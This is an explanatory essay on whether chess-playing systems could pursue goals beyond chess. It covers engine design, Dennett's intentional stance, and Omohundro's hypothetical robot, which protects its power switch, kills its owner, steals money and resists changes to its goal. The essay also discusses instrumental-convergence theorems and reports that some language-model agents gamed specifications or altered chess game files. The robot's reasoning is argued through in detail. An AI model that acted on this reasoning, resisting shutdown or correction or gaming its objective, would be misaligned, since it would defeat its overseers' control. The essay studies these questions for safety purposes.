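# Could a chess-playing system come to pursue goals beyond chess?

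## In what sense does a chess program have a goal?

Philosophers and computer scientists have long used the chess program as a stock example of a machine that pursues a goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and take resources from others in order to win more games, unless its makers took special care. Critics reply that a chess program cannot pursue anything outside the game it searches.

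Part of the disagreement comes from the terms "chess program", which covers machines that work in very different ways, and "goal", which people use to mean a designer's intentions, a number inside a computer or a pattern in behaviour.

### How three kinds of player choose a move

A small position shows the differences. Chess players name squares by a letter, a to h from White's left, and a number, 1 to 8 from White's side. White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, White is a pawn behind, and the white rook can take the pawn on a7. That capture loses the game because the rook leaves the first rank, and Black's rook can then move to d1 and give checkmate, since White's own pawns block the king's escape. A sensible move is to push the pawn on h2 to h3, which gives the king a way out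 and keeps the pawn on a7 under attack.

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a legal move. Engines in the tradition of Deep Blue have two main parts, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function that gives each position a score. The branching set of moves and replies is the game tree. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed an evaluation along these lines:

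f = Σ value × (White's number − Black's number) + smaller terms

The sum includes each kind of piece, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The smaller terms cover weak pawns and the number of available moves. Shannon gave the king an artificial value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else.

Without the smaller terms, the position above scores −1 for White. A program that looks only one move ahead compares White's nineteen legal moves, finds that taking the pawn raises the score to 0, and takes it. A program that also examines Black's replies sees that the capture allows checkmate, which scores −200. After h3, the score stays at −1 whatever Black replies, so the program plays h3. This rule is called minimax. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score for White, then chooses the move whose worst reply is least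 bad.

best move = the m that maximises min over r of f(position after m, then r)

Several other quiet moves also score −1, so the program has to look further ahead, or use the smaller terms, to choose between them. Once it has calculated that h3 guarantees −1, it can discard the capture as soon as it finds one reply that mates, without examining Black's other replies. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

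Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss when both sides play perfectly. This result is the position's minimax value. An engine that could search every line of play to the end would know this value, but in most positions the search would take too long, so the engine acts on an estimate. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to find the first move of a perfect game. Programmers have worked out exact tables for positions with up to six or seven pieces, but the position above has eleven.

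DeepMind's program AlphaZero makes its estimates differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and almost no other knowledge of the game. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then simulates many lines of play, favouring moves the network rates highly and moves the search has tried less often. AlphaZero plays the move the search has tried most.

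In the example, a half-trained network might well favour the capture on a7. Eventually a simulation continues with the rook to d1, which ends the game, and the rules score it −1 for White. That score lowers the capture's average, so later simulations shift to other moves, and h3 or another safe move ends up with the most visits. AlphaZero averages the results of the lines it has tried, whereas minimax would use the worst result, but both methods reject the capture here.

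The network improves through self-play, in which AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and learns from the result. Each finished game yields a number z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises a wrong forecast v of the result. The logarithm term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves. The term in c keeps the network's adjustable numbers small. After nine hours of this training, over 44 million games, AlphaZero played a hundred games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, then a champion engine, and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

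The two designs have since become more alike. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, dropped the last of its handwritten evaluation and now scores positions with neural networks. Stockfish 18 (2026) was developed using more than 100 billion positions scored by Lc0, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second.

A language-model agent is developed differently. A language model is a neural network that its makers first train to predict the next word of a text and then usually train further on tasks with rewards. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and some tools and lets it act over many steps. In the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025), the model uses tools to fetch the current board and the list of legal moves, but it does not get the history of the game. Given the position above, such a model might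 request the board, write a few lines of reasoning that may or may not include the mate on d1, and then submit a move. It does not have to build a game tree or calculate a score. The instruction to win is part of the text it reads.

The benchmark's designers first had over fifty models play thirty games each against an opponent that moves at random. They wanted to know which models played well enough to face a real engine and which could finish a game without breaking the instructions, a test that engines don't need. Language models can nevertheless play strong chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a model called Queen whose rating rose from 1782 to 2697, on the Lichess website's scale, over seven rounds of training on the results of search. In 32 games against engines of varying strength, it finished more than 450 points above a Google Gemini model,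 which had no such special chess training.

### Purpose, objective and goal

The statement "Stockfish's goal is to win" can be about the people who wrote the program, the number it maximises or how its games go.

People who work on chess programs have their own purposes for them. Shannon thought a chess machine was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would lead to machines that route telephone calls or design electrical filters. The Stockfish developers want a free engine that anyone can use for analysis. Neither purpose is part of the calculation of a move.

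An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a standard model of AI in which people define the objective and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. Even in chess, the objective can be defined in more than one way. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in the game of Go, maximised the probability of winning, while AlphaZero maximises the expected result, with a draw counted as zero. Under this objective, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing, whereas a chess player that maximised only the probability of winning would always take the gamble. AlphaZero's training also counted games that went on too long as draws, a rule that the chess federations do not have. The meaning of an engine's score can change too. An evaluation of +1 in Stockfish used to correspond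 to the value of a pawn, but since Stockfish 15.1 (2022) it has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

A goal, as distinct from an objective, is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Changing the circumstances therefore reveals the goal. If the black rook is on c8 instead of d8, the engine still declines the pawn, since the mate now comes on c1. If White's h-pawn is on h3 from the start, so that the king already has its way out, the engine takes the pawn. In each case the program avoids losing and plays for the best result it can get, though whether it takes the pawn or pushes the h-pawn varies.

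The same cases illustrate an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A pawn is worth having when it helps to win the game, and the engine gives it up when it does not. Omohundro's argument about the robot applies this reasoning to electricity and computing power.

A program's objective can differ from its goal even within the game. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that the checkers programs of the time played strongly until few pieces remained, then became clumsy at finishing off the opponent. Their programmers had mostly given them a single strategy for every stage of the game, with weights for such things as pieces and mobility. The designers wanted the programs to win, but the formula rewarded advantages that usually lead to a win, so near the end of a game a program could keep collecting advantages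 without winning. Someone who knew only the designers' intentions, or only the formula, would have misjudged how the program played.

### The intentional stance

Philosophers have long asked whether a chess computer really has a goal or whether that is only a manner of speaking. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, approached the question by distinguishing three ways an opponent could try to predict the computer's next move.

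Someone who knows a chess program can predict its moves by following its instructions step by step, assuming that nothing breaks. Dennett called this the design stance. One could also, in principle, predict a move by tracing the machine's physical state from the input to the printed reply. This is the physical stance, which is useful for repairing the machine but impractical for playing chess against it. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were already too complicated for either method to help an opponent much. An opponent could instead treat the machine as having goals and information, work out the most rational move, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

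This stance works well on the position with the two rooks. A person who assumes that White is trying to win and has registered the threat on d1 will expect the pawn on a7 to survive the next move, and can predict this without knowing anything about pruning, simulated games or language models. The prediction is riskier for a language model, which may miss the mate. Dennett allowed for such failures, because anyone who takes this stance assumes that the system is well designed, and their predictions go wrong wherever the design has a weakness.

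Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought it a mistake to then ask whether a chess computer really has desires. The predictions are the same whether one calls the ascribed beliefs "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". He did not mean that a chess computer resembles a person. Unlike any human or animal, it is a machine for playing chess, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial".

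On Dennett's account, it is reasonable to say that a chess program wants to win insofar as this helps us predict what it will do, and in his example every prediction is about a move on the board. He then imagined a visitor to a distant planet who finds strange creatures there. If natural selection has shaped them, the visitor can reasonably credit them with goals that serve their survival. A chess computer did not evolve by natural selection. Its opponent infers its goals from the rules of chess, and would need separate evidence before saying that it wants to stay switched on.

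### Where the outside world can enter

A game-playing system can pursue something beyond its game only if it is connected in some way to the world outside the game. The connection could be through what the system represents, what its objective depends on, what its actions can affect, or what its training rewards. These four categories are a convenient way to sort the arguments, but nobody has derived them from a theory, and in some systems they overlap.

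A classical engine represents very little. Shannon defined a position as the places of the pieces, the side to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's network receives 119 eight-by-eight grids, which hold the last eight positions and a few counters. None of the grids represents the opponent, the computer or the room. Russell remarks that a chess program plans very well but cannot remember at all. Still, a chess program can take in some information about the world outside the game. Stockfish has a setting, Move Overhead, that allows for time lost between the engine and the software around it. Wiener thought it quite legitimate to play against the known habits of a particular opponent, and a machine that did so would need a record of that opponent's past games. A language model is at the opposite extreme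 from a classical engine, having trained on text about chess, chess software, computers and most other things people write about.

Shannon's objective, f, depends on the pieces and their arrangement, and AlphaZero's, z, depends on the final position and the rules. Two games that end in the same checkmate receive the same score, regardless of what happened outside the game. An instruction in English doesn't limit the objective so sharply. "Win the game" could refer to the position on the board, the result that a server records or the approval of whoever gave the instruction.

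AlphaZero's network can assign probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The agents in *LLM CHESS* can look at the board and the legal moves and then choose one. If the same language model were given a command line, it could, without any modification, read files, start other programs and change the data that stores the game.

Training is the least visible of the four because it happens before the system plays. In self-play chess, the reward depends only on the result of the game, although what the network learns internally is a separate question. A language model has been rewarded on many tasks, few of which involve chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in which models could earn a high score through unintended actions, which is known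 as specification gaming. Every model tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, and using rewards to train models to reason raised the rate substantially. A model could carry such a habit into chess even if the habit had never been rewarded in a chess game.

A system may be able to represent the outside world but not affect it, or the reverse. A language model that can submit only legal moves has plenty of information about power switches but cannot operate one. If someone wired an ordinary chess engine to a motor, so that every capture on the screen ran the motor, the engine would affect the room without representing it.

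### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that a machine can produce something people did not put into it. His evidence was IBM's checkers program, which adjusted the weights in its own evaluation function by going back over past games. After some hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

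Wiener worried about machines acting quickly on badly chosen purposes. He did not conclude that the machine had acquired ambitions. A machine may act so fast that people learn what was wrong only after the damage is done. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns, and to an automatic bottle factory set to maximum productivity. The factory's owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere efficiently once such a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

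Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably leave nobody alive. Its builders would have to train it on war games, much as commanders already learned strategy. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. Wiener warned that if those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices every interest the country has, including its survival.

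The machine in this example pursues only points in its game. It does not resist its operators or gather resources. Its moves have effects outside the game only when people connect them to real weapons.

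## Why might a chess robot resist being switched off?

Omohundro's chess robot, like Wiener's war-game machine, is given only a game to pursue, but it also tries to keep itself running, which Wiener's machine does not. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected the robot to break into other machines and copy itself too, though nobody would have programmed it to do any of this. He argued that the behaviour comes from having a goal and being capable enough to pursue it.

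Omohundro told the story of the chess robot many times, and the strength of its conclusion varied. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues only that a system should try to stay on if it aims to play good chess and would play none once it was off.

### The premises

Omohundro gives the robot a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the future could go, with higher numbers for futures the robot ranks higher. This one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players:

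U = number of future games won against good opponents

To calculate an action's expected utility, the robot multiplies the U of each possible outcome by the probability it gives that outcome, and adds up the results. The argument then needs six premises.

1. The robot ranks futures only by U, and the games that U counts take place in the physical world.
2. It takes whichever available action has the highest expected utility.
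3. Once someone switches it off, it wins no more games.
4. It knows that someone may switch it off, and that its games would then stop.
5. It can do something to make this less likely.
6. Doing so can be expected to save more games than it costs.

Therefore the robot will not simply carry on playing and leave the switch alone.

The 2016 sentence includes the robot's goal and the effect of shutdown, but not what the robot knows, how it could resist shutdown, or the downsides of resisting. It therefore supports only the conclusion that the robot has some reason to stay on.

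Omohundro did argue for the premise about maximising expected utility. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and energy, and rivals could exploit these preferences for money. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove them, and a theorem in economics holds that an agent without such weaknesses acts as if it were maximising some expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney also uses this premise, which is standard in the field, but he doubts that optimisation must produce agents of this kind. Even if it does, the theorem doesn't specify which outcomes have high utility. A consistent agent could still rank futures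 in which it obeys its owner above all others.

### The shutdown calculation

Suppose the robot earns one point per game won, wins five games a day and has 1,000 days of play ahead of it. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tomorrow, before the first game. The robot can prevent this, perhaps by moving its power supply out of reach, but doing so would take up two days of play.

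leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 4,500 expected wins

protect the switch: 998 × 5 = 4,990 expected wins

Protecting the switch is worth 490 extra wins to the robot. Once switched off, it earns no more points, and it compares that outcome with the points it could have earned by staying on. U contains no term for staying on and no penalty for being off.

The robot would give up anything short of 100 days' play to remove the risk. If removing it took two days, the robot would act on any risk above 0.2%. It would even try a method with a one-in-fifty chance of success, because the attempt would still gain it about one game on average. These thresholds depend on the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. If it put the risk at 0.1% when the real figure was 10%, it would leave the switch alone, expecting 4,995 wins.

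Omohundro's chess robot becomes a killer when its owner keeps trying to switch it off. If there is a 10% chance of shutdown every morning, a robot that does nothing to prevent it can expect about nine days of play, or 45 wins. Blocking a single attempt would gain roughly one day on average and lose two, so the robot would have no reason to do it. Blocking all future attempts could gain up to about 990 days. As Omohundro points out, nothing in the chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder, so the robot would consider only how a killing affected its games. But the arithmetic does not show that violence would be the best way to stop the owner. A killing would probably bring the police, who can also cut off the electricity, so a robot that understood this would look for a less conspicuous method.

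### Copies, computers and checkers

The other behaviours in Omohundro's list come from the same comparison. Besides self-protection, his 2012 chapter lists replication, resource acquisition, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement.

Whether the robot copies itself depends on whose wins count. Suppose building a copy takes 50 days, after which both machines win five games a day for the remaining 950. If U includes the copy's wins, copying raises the total from 5,000 to 9,500. If U includes only the original's wins, copying lowers the total to 4,750, and the robot has no reason to do it unless the copy can help in another way, such as guarding the power supply. Omohundro wrote that the benefit of replication depends on how the goal is formulated. He also thought that a robot with copies would usually still protect itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to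 the goal than of theirs.

More computing power would let the robot search further ahead. If that meant six wins a day instead of five, it would be worth 1,000 extra games. The robot could also use money, which Omohundro imagines it spending on chess books and tutors. He concludes that it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Improving its own search program would help in a similar way to buying hardware, and the robot would only have to do it once to benefit for as long as it plays.

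The robot's owner might also decide to change its utility function so that it spends half its time on checkers. It would then win 2,500 games of chess and perhaps 2,500 of checkers, and the new function would count them all. But the robot judges the change by its current function, which gives no points for checkers. The change would halve its score, so it resists. It would accept the change if the only alternative were permanent shutdown, since 2,500 wins are better than none. Omohundro makes the same exception, comparing such systems to criminals who agree to rehabilitation to avoid prison.

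If designers forbid each bad behaviour separately, the robot may find other ways to get money, because money is still useful to it. In a magazine article on the Self-Aware Systems site, Omohundro imagines giving the robot a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, so that it will not rob the people using it. The robot robs them from just over ten feet away. If its designers teach it that stealing is wrong, it looks for a way of getting money from people that does not count as stealing, and if they forbid force, it hires someone. Omohundro preferred to limit the robot's resources to a fixed pool, or to make it place a high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances.

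### What the robot must value, know and be able to do

Unlike an ordinary chess engine such as Stockfish, this robot is assumed to value games in the physical world, know that someone can switch it off, and have some means of preventing this. Stockfish's evaluation scores positions, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a goal of that kind has no meaning outside the positions the program searches.

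In the 2008 talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. He says it doesn't matter whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. His argument therefore covers many kinds of program, but it doesn't apply to a particular one until someone has shown that the program acts in the world in this sense.

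The robot's reason to resist being switched off also depends on what exactly it values. It presumably has a memory register that counts its wins. Omohundro notes that if the robot's utility function, U, is the number in that register, the robot can raise it without playing, and he recommends defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. That removes one way of cheating, but it also gives the robot a reason to protect the machine that plays the games. A robot that wanted to win only one game would have much less to protect than one that wanted to win many.

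According to an essay on the website Human Progress, people expect machines to protect themselves only because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew was a product of natural selection. On this view, nobody should assume that an AI system with goals will also try to preserve itself, unless engineers breed such systems under blind selection pressures. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the robot would have a survival instinct, but Omohundro's calculation does not depend on one. It applies equally to a machine designed from scratch, provided that the machine has the long-term goal he describes. The essay's point is more useful as a reason to ask where such a goal would come from.

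Tim Tyler, who otherwise agreed with much of Omohundro's analysis, thought that designers could remove the incentive directly. In his undated essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, he points out that designers control the utility of being off, and proposes keeping it equal at all times to the expected utility of staying on. In the example, the robot would then receive 5,000 points if its owner switched it off. Leaving the switch alone would be worth 5,000 points whatever happened, and protecting it would be worth 4,990, so the robot would leave it alone. The two utilities have to be equal, or nearly so, because if being off were worth 6,000 points, the robot would do better by getting someone to switch it off.

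Tyler also saw that designers would have to specify what "off" means. A robot might have built other machines or hired people to carry on its work, and these helpers would keep working after it stopped. If ordered to do nothing ever again, it might also destroy itself to comply, which would harm whatever was nearby. His solution was to first put the machine into a quiet state, in which its utility depends on doing none of its previous work and it has a reason to call off its helpers. He thought the whole problem was reasonably tractable.

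### Do most goals lead to the same behaviour?

Omohundro said that he chose chess because it is easy to understand and seems harmless, and that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. If this is true, people could predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

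Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a mathematical version of this argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region from those made possible by the resources it assigns there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state, and the agent follows the best strategy its resources allow.

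A chess hall and a neighbour's shed full of charged batteries could be two such regions. The robot's utility depends only on the final scoreboard in the hall. Using only its own power, it can win at most 5,000 games. Fetching the batteries uses some power, but they hold enough to replace it and let the robot win 6,000 games. A strategy that takes nothing from the shed therefore cannot be the best.

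The theorem generalises this. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and let u be the most utility it can achieve elsewhere without that region's resources. If the agent can extract resources from the region that replace whatever it uses, and those resources let it achieve more than u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. A further theorem covers agents that care about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds whenever the agent can achieve more than u + Δ elsewhere. A robot that valued an untouched shed at 500 games would still take batteries, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a robot that valued it at 1,500.

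Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If its own region is 0000 and it is indifferent to a neighbouring region that is 0110, it burns all four of the neighbour's bits and uses the energy to turn its own region into 1111. If it also cares about the neighbouring region, it sets those bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. It changes the neighbouring region in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer critics who expected intelligent machines to trade with people or ignore them. The agent in the model trades only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

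The theorems are more relevant to the robot's thefts than to its resistance to shutdown. The agent in the model stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all the agent's useful actions when some region enters a certain state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this treats self-preservation only crudely. They also assume an agent that finds the best strategy however hard it is to find, and say the model cannot show when an agent with limited abilities would begin to behave this way.

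Turner and colleagues addressed shutdown more directly in 2021. Their agent moves forever through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes their main result, which is that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

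A small example shows how symmetry can make most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot that lets itself be switched off stays in one state for good, while a robot that stays on can settle permanently in any of three others. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and each state receives the highest reward in six of them. In the 18 cases where the off state does not have the highest reward, a sufficiently patient robot does best to stay on. The same three-quarters proportion holds for any four different rewards.

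That proportion depends on how the states are listed. If the robot could arrange to be switched off in any of three rooms, and each room counted as a different state, there would be three ways to be off and three ways to be on, and half the assignments would favour shutdown. It is also a proportion of possible reward functions, but designers do not pick a chess robot's reward at random, and someone who knows the reward can work out the best action directly.

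Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Clark writes that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many kinds of decision-maker that do not find the optimal policy, as long as changing their objective can redirect them. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical and assumes that the agent has acquired such a goal. They did not test it on trained systems.

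Tarsney reports that the philosopher Thorstad examined several of these theorems and concluded that they do not show what people have taken them to show and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney himself objects that the theorems rely on particular kinds of goal, such as a sum of rewards over time, and on particular environments, such as one that divides neatly into regions. They are therefore too narrow to support a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

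His own version represents a choice as a tree, in which the agent chooses some branches and chance decides others. Each plan the agent could follow gives a probability to every final outcome, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. In his simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. To model ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome. He proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. The larger set of lotteries includes the best one from the smaller set, so the agent never loses by choosing the larger set, and it gains under some utility functions. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, as it might for an agent with extra money or computing power,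 the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Survival fits this definition if we assume, as an idealisation, that the robot could get the same lottery over outcomes by staying on and sitting idle as by being switched off. A robot that is off can't act, so it has only that one lottery, while staying on would give it that lottery and others.

Another philosopher, Gallow, is more doubtful about survival. As Clark summarises his argument, randomly chosen desires only bias an agent's choices. Gallow finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards staying alive. He would give no better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. Tarsney's assumption about idleness may explain the difference. An idle robot still uses electricity and takes up space, and its owner may treat it differently from one that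 is off. An agent that cared most about keeping the electricity bill down could prefer to be off. Gallow also warns that if "power" just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his theorems are still informative, because they imply that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to reach a more powerful position.

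Tarsney acknowledges that the theorems rarely apply. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option offers everything the other does. For example, the robot has a 90% chance of winning all 5,000 games if it leaves its switch alone, but it can win at most 4,990 if it spends two days protecting the switch. Tarsney's definition therefore does not rank the two options. We can rank them because we know that the robot wants to win as many games as possible. He thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

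### Shutdown as a loss by entailment

The case for a chess robot resisting shutdown may not depend on what most goals favour. Clark concedes that Gallow's analysis finds no general bias towards survival, but replies that some goals require the agent to keep operating for a period, so shutting it down early necessarily lowers its chance of success. A robot that counts only its own wins cannot win a game on day 500 if someone switched it off on day 1. This is the third premise of the chess argument, and it is less secure for a robot that also counts its copies' wins, since those can continue after the original is off.

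The reply shows that shutdown would be a loss, but not how large the loss is or what the robot will do about it. Clark accepts this limit, writing that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". If the robot has no worthwhile way to make shutdown less likely, the incentive won't affect what it does. If it does have one, it might remove the people who control the switch, influence them, make itself indispensable or comply, depending on what it would have to give up for each. The owner of a chess robot may be less likely to switch it off if it is good company, and the robot might manage that without giving up any games.

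Clark's argument also requires the agent to treat its objective as settled and to expect no benefit from being overridden. If the owner switches the robot off for ten days to repair a fault, and it then wins six games a day instead of five, it will win 990 × 6 = 5,940 games instead of 5,000. The same utility function that made it protect the switch now gives it a reason to let the owner switch it off. Clark adds that an agent uncertain about its own objective can also have a reason to defer to people, depending on how well it judges that uncertainty and how rationally they behave.

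The argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences. For some pairs of futures, such an agent neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Clark notes that the philosopher Thornley has proposed designing agents this way so that they will allow themselves to be shut down. A robot with no preference between a short career and a long one would have no reason to give up two days' play to get the long one.

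## Could a program confined to chess moves affect anything else?

Omohundro's robot can act to protect its power supply, but an ordinary chess engine can only return a move. Several critics have therefore concluded that his argument cannot apply to such a program, however fast its computer.

### The search-space objection

The fullest statement of this objection is a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), a research project at Utrecht University under the logician Jan Broersen. The post argues that people who write a chess program define a search space, which is the game of chess, and a procedure for finding good moves within it. The program's goal is defined only in relation to that space. Winning means reaching certain positions by legal moves, and a bank robbery is neither a position nor a legal move. More computing power lets the program search more of the space,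 but it cannot give the goal a meaning outside it. The post therefore calls it impossible by definition for a chess program to start pursuing its goal outside the game.

The post adds that it makes no difference whether the program uses handwritten rules, neural networks or evolutionary methods, since these are only different ways of finding good strategies within the game. Someone could reply that the search space can be widened, and that a program whose options included actions in the outside world might find the tactics Omohundro describes. The post argues that this reply assumes what it needs to show. As an example, it says that if people taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, it would be no surprise if the drone killed its opponent.

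This answer concedes a good deal, since Omohundro's robot is more like the drone than Stockfish. The post presents his argument as a warning about simple chess algorithms, but it covers only systems that act in the world. His argument about the robot is therefore compatible with the post's argument about Stockfish.

The post's scepticism also went beyond chess. The project's *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, dismisses warnings of an AI takeover as groundless. It attributes the danger to people who overestimate machines and give them responsibilities they cannot handle. The search-space objection could be right about chess engines without supporting this much broader claim.

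### What more search can change

We can state the objection more exactly. Let s be the position on the board, and let Vₙ(s, m) be the engine's estimate of how well move m will turn out, once it has examined n positions. The engine follows the rule

move played = the legal move m with the highest Vₙ(s, m)

More computing power raises n. As n grows, Vₙ approaches the minimax value of the position after m, as long as the search eventually explores every line. With unlimited search, the engine would determine which of its moves win, draw or lose.

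Endgame tablebases, which are exact tables for positions with few pieces, have already reached this end point. In *Road to Perfection*, Haque (2021) compared the play of the engine Lc0 against them. A tablebase makes no plans, since someone just looks up a position and reads off the result. An engine with unlimited search would choose from the moves that such a table marks as best, and it would be no more likely than the table to try to obtain electricity.

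In the position with the two rooks, suppose the owner is on the way to switch off the computer, and someone has wired the board so that capturing the pawn on a7 locks the owner out of the room. A robot with the goal of winning hundreds of future games might well take the pawn and lose this game so that it could keep playing. The engine doesn't take the pawn, because the capture allows mate on d1 and the lock doesn't affect any of the numbers it compares, and searching a billion more positions wouldn't change that.

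So the objection is correct about how the engine scores its moves, but events outside the board can still influence the choice by changing n. If other software kept the computer so busy that the search never reached Black's replies, the engine would take the pawn and lose. That software would then have decided the game, although the engine had no information about it.

The engine also affects the computer it runs on. It uses memory and processor time, warms the room, and can slow down other programs on a laptop during a long analysis. Some of these side effects might help the engine, for instance if a competing program became so slow that its user closed it. But the search does not rank moves by their side effects, so a classical engine has no tendency to produce helpful ones more often than harmful ones.

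### A list of harmless moves

The post's author found no one else making the same criticism online, but other people had made similar ones. *The AI That Will Overwhelm Us All* (2017) argues that a learning system can never output killing all the humans unless that was an output in its training data or an acceptable result of its learning. By this argument, a spam filter could not produce such an output because nothing in its training would lead to it. The argument is too strong if it means that learning systems cannot produce anything new, since AlphaZero began with no example games. It is more plausible as a claim about the kinds of output available to a system, since AlphaZero could find new moves but could output only moves.

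*Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) argues that a chess bot is not really trying to win, because it does not seek out more games, bait weaker opponents into mistakes or object when an opponent makes an illegal move. In a discussion of the post, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied that chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs, whether or not they have goals. The employee said that someone could generate every output in advance and check whether any was liable to kill everyone. The employee had also never heard anyone at MIRI say that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous, a belief the post attributes to several people in the field.

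The two could both be right about the bot's behaviour. A program that steers towards checkmate in one position after another has a goal within the game, but that goal doesn't require it to look for more games. The employee's explanation, unlike the post's, also accounts for the difference between a chess program and a language-model agent. AlphaZero has 4,672 encoded moves, few enough for a person to read through, whereas nobody could read through everything a language-model agent might type into a command line. Some such agents have altered the files of a chess game instead of playing it.

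Still, this kind of check covers only the list of moves, which would not show how long the program took to choose a move, how much memory it used or what the computer did as a result. It also would not show what someone had connected the program to, such as the lock on the door. These omissions could matter if the program learns from its side effects, but otherwise they hardly matter.

### How an engine might learn to kill other programs

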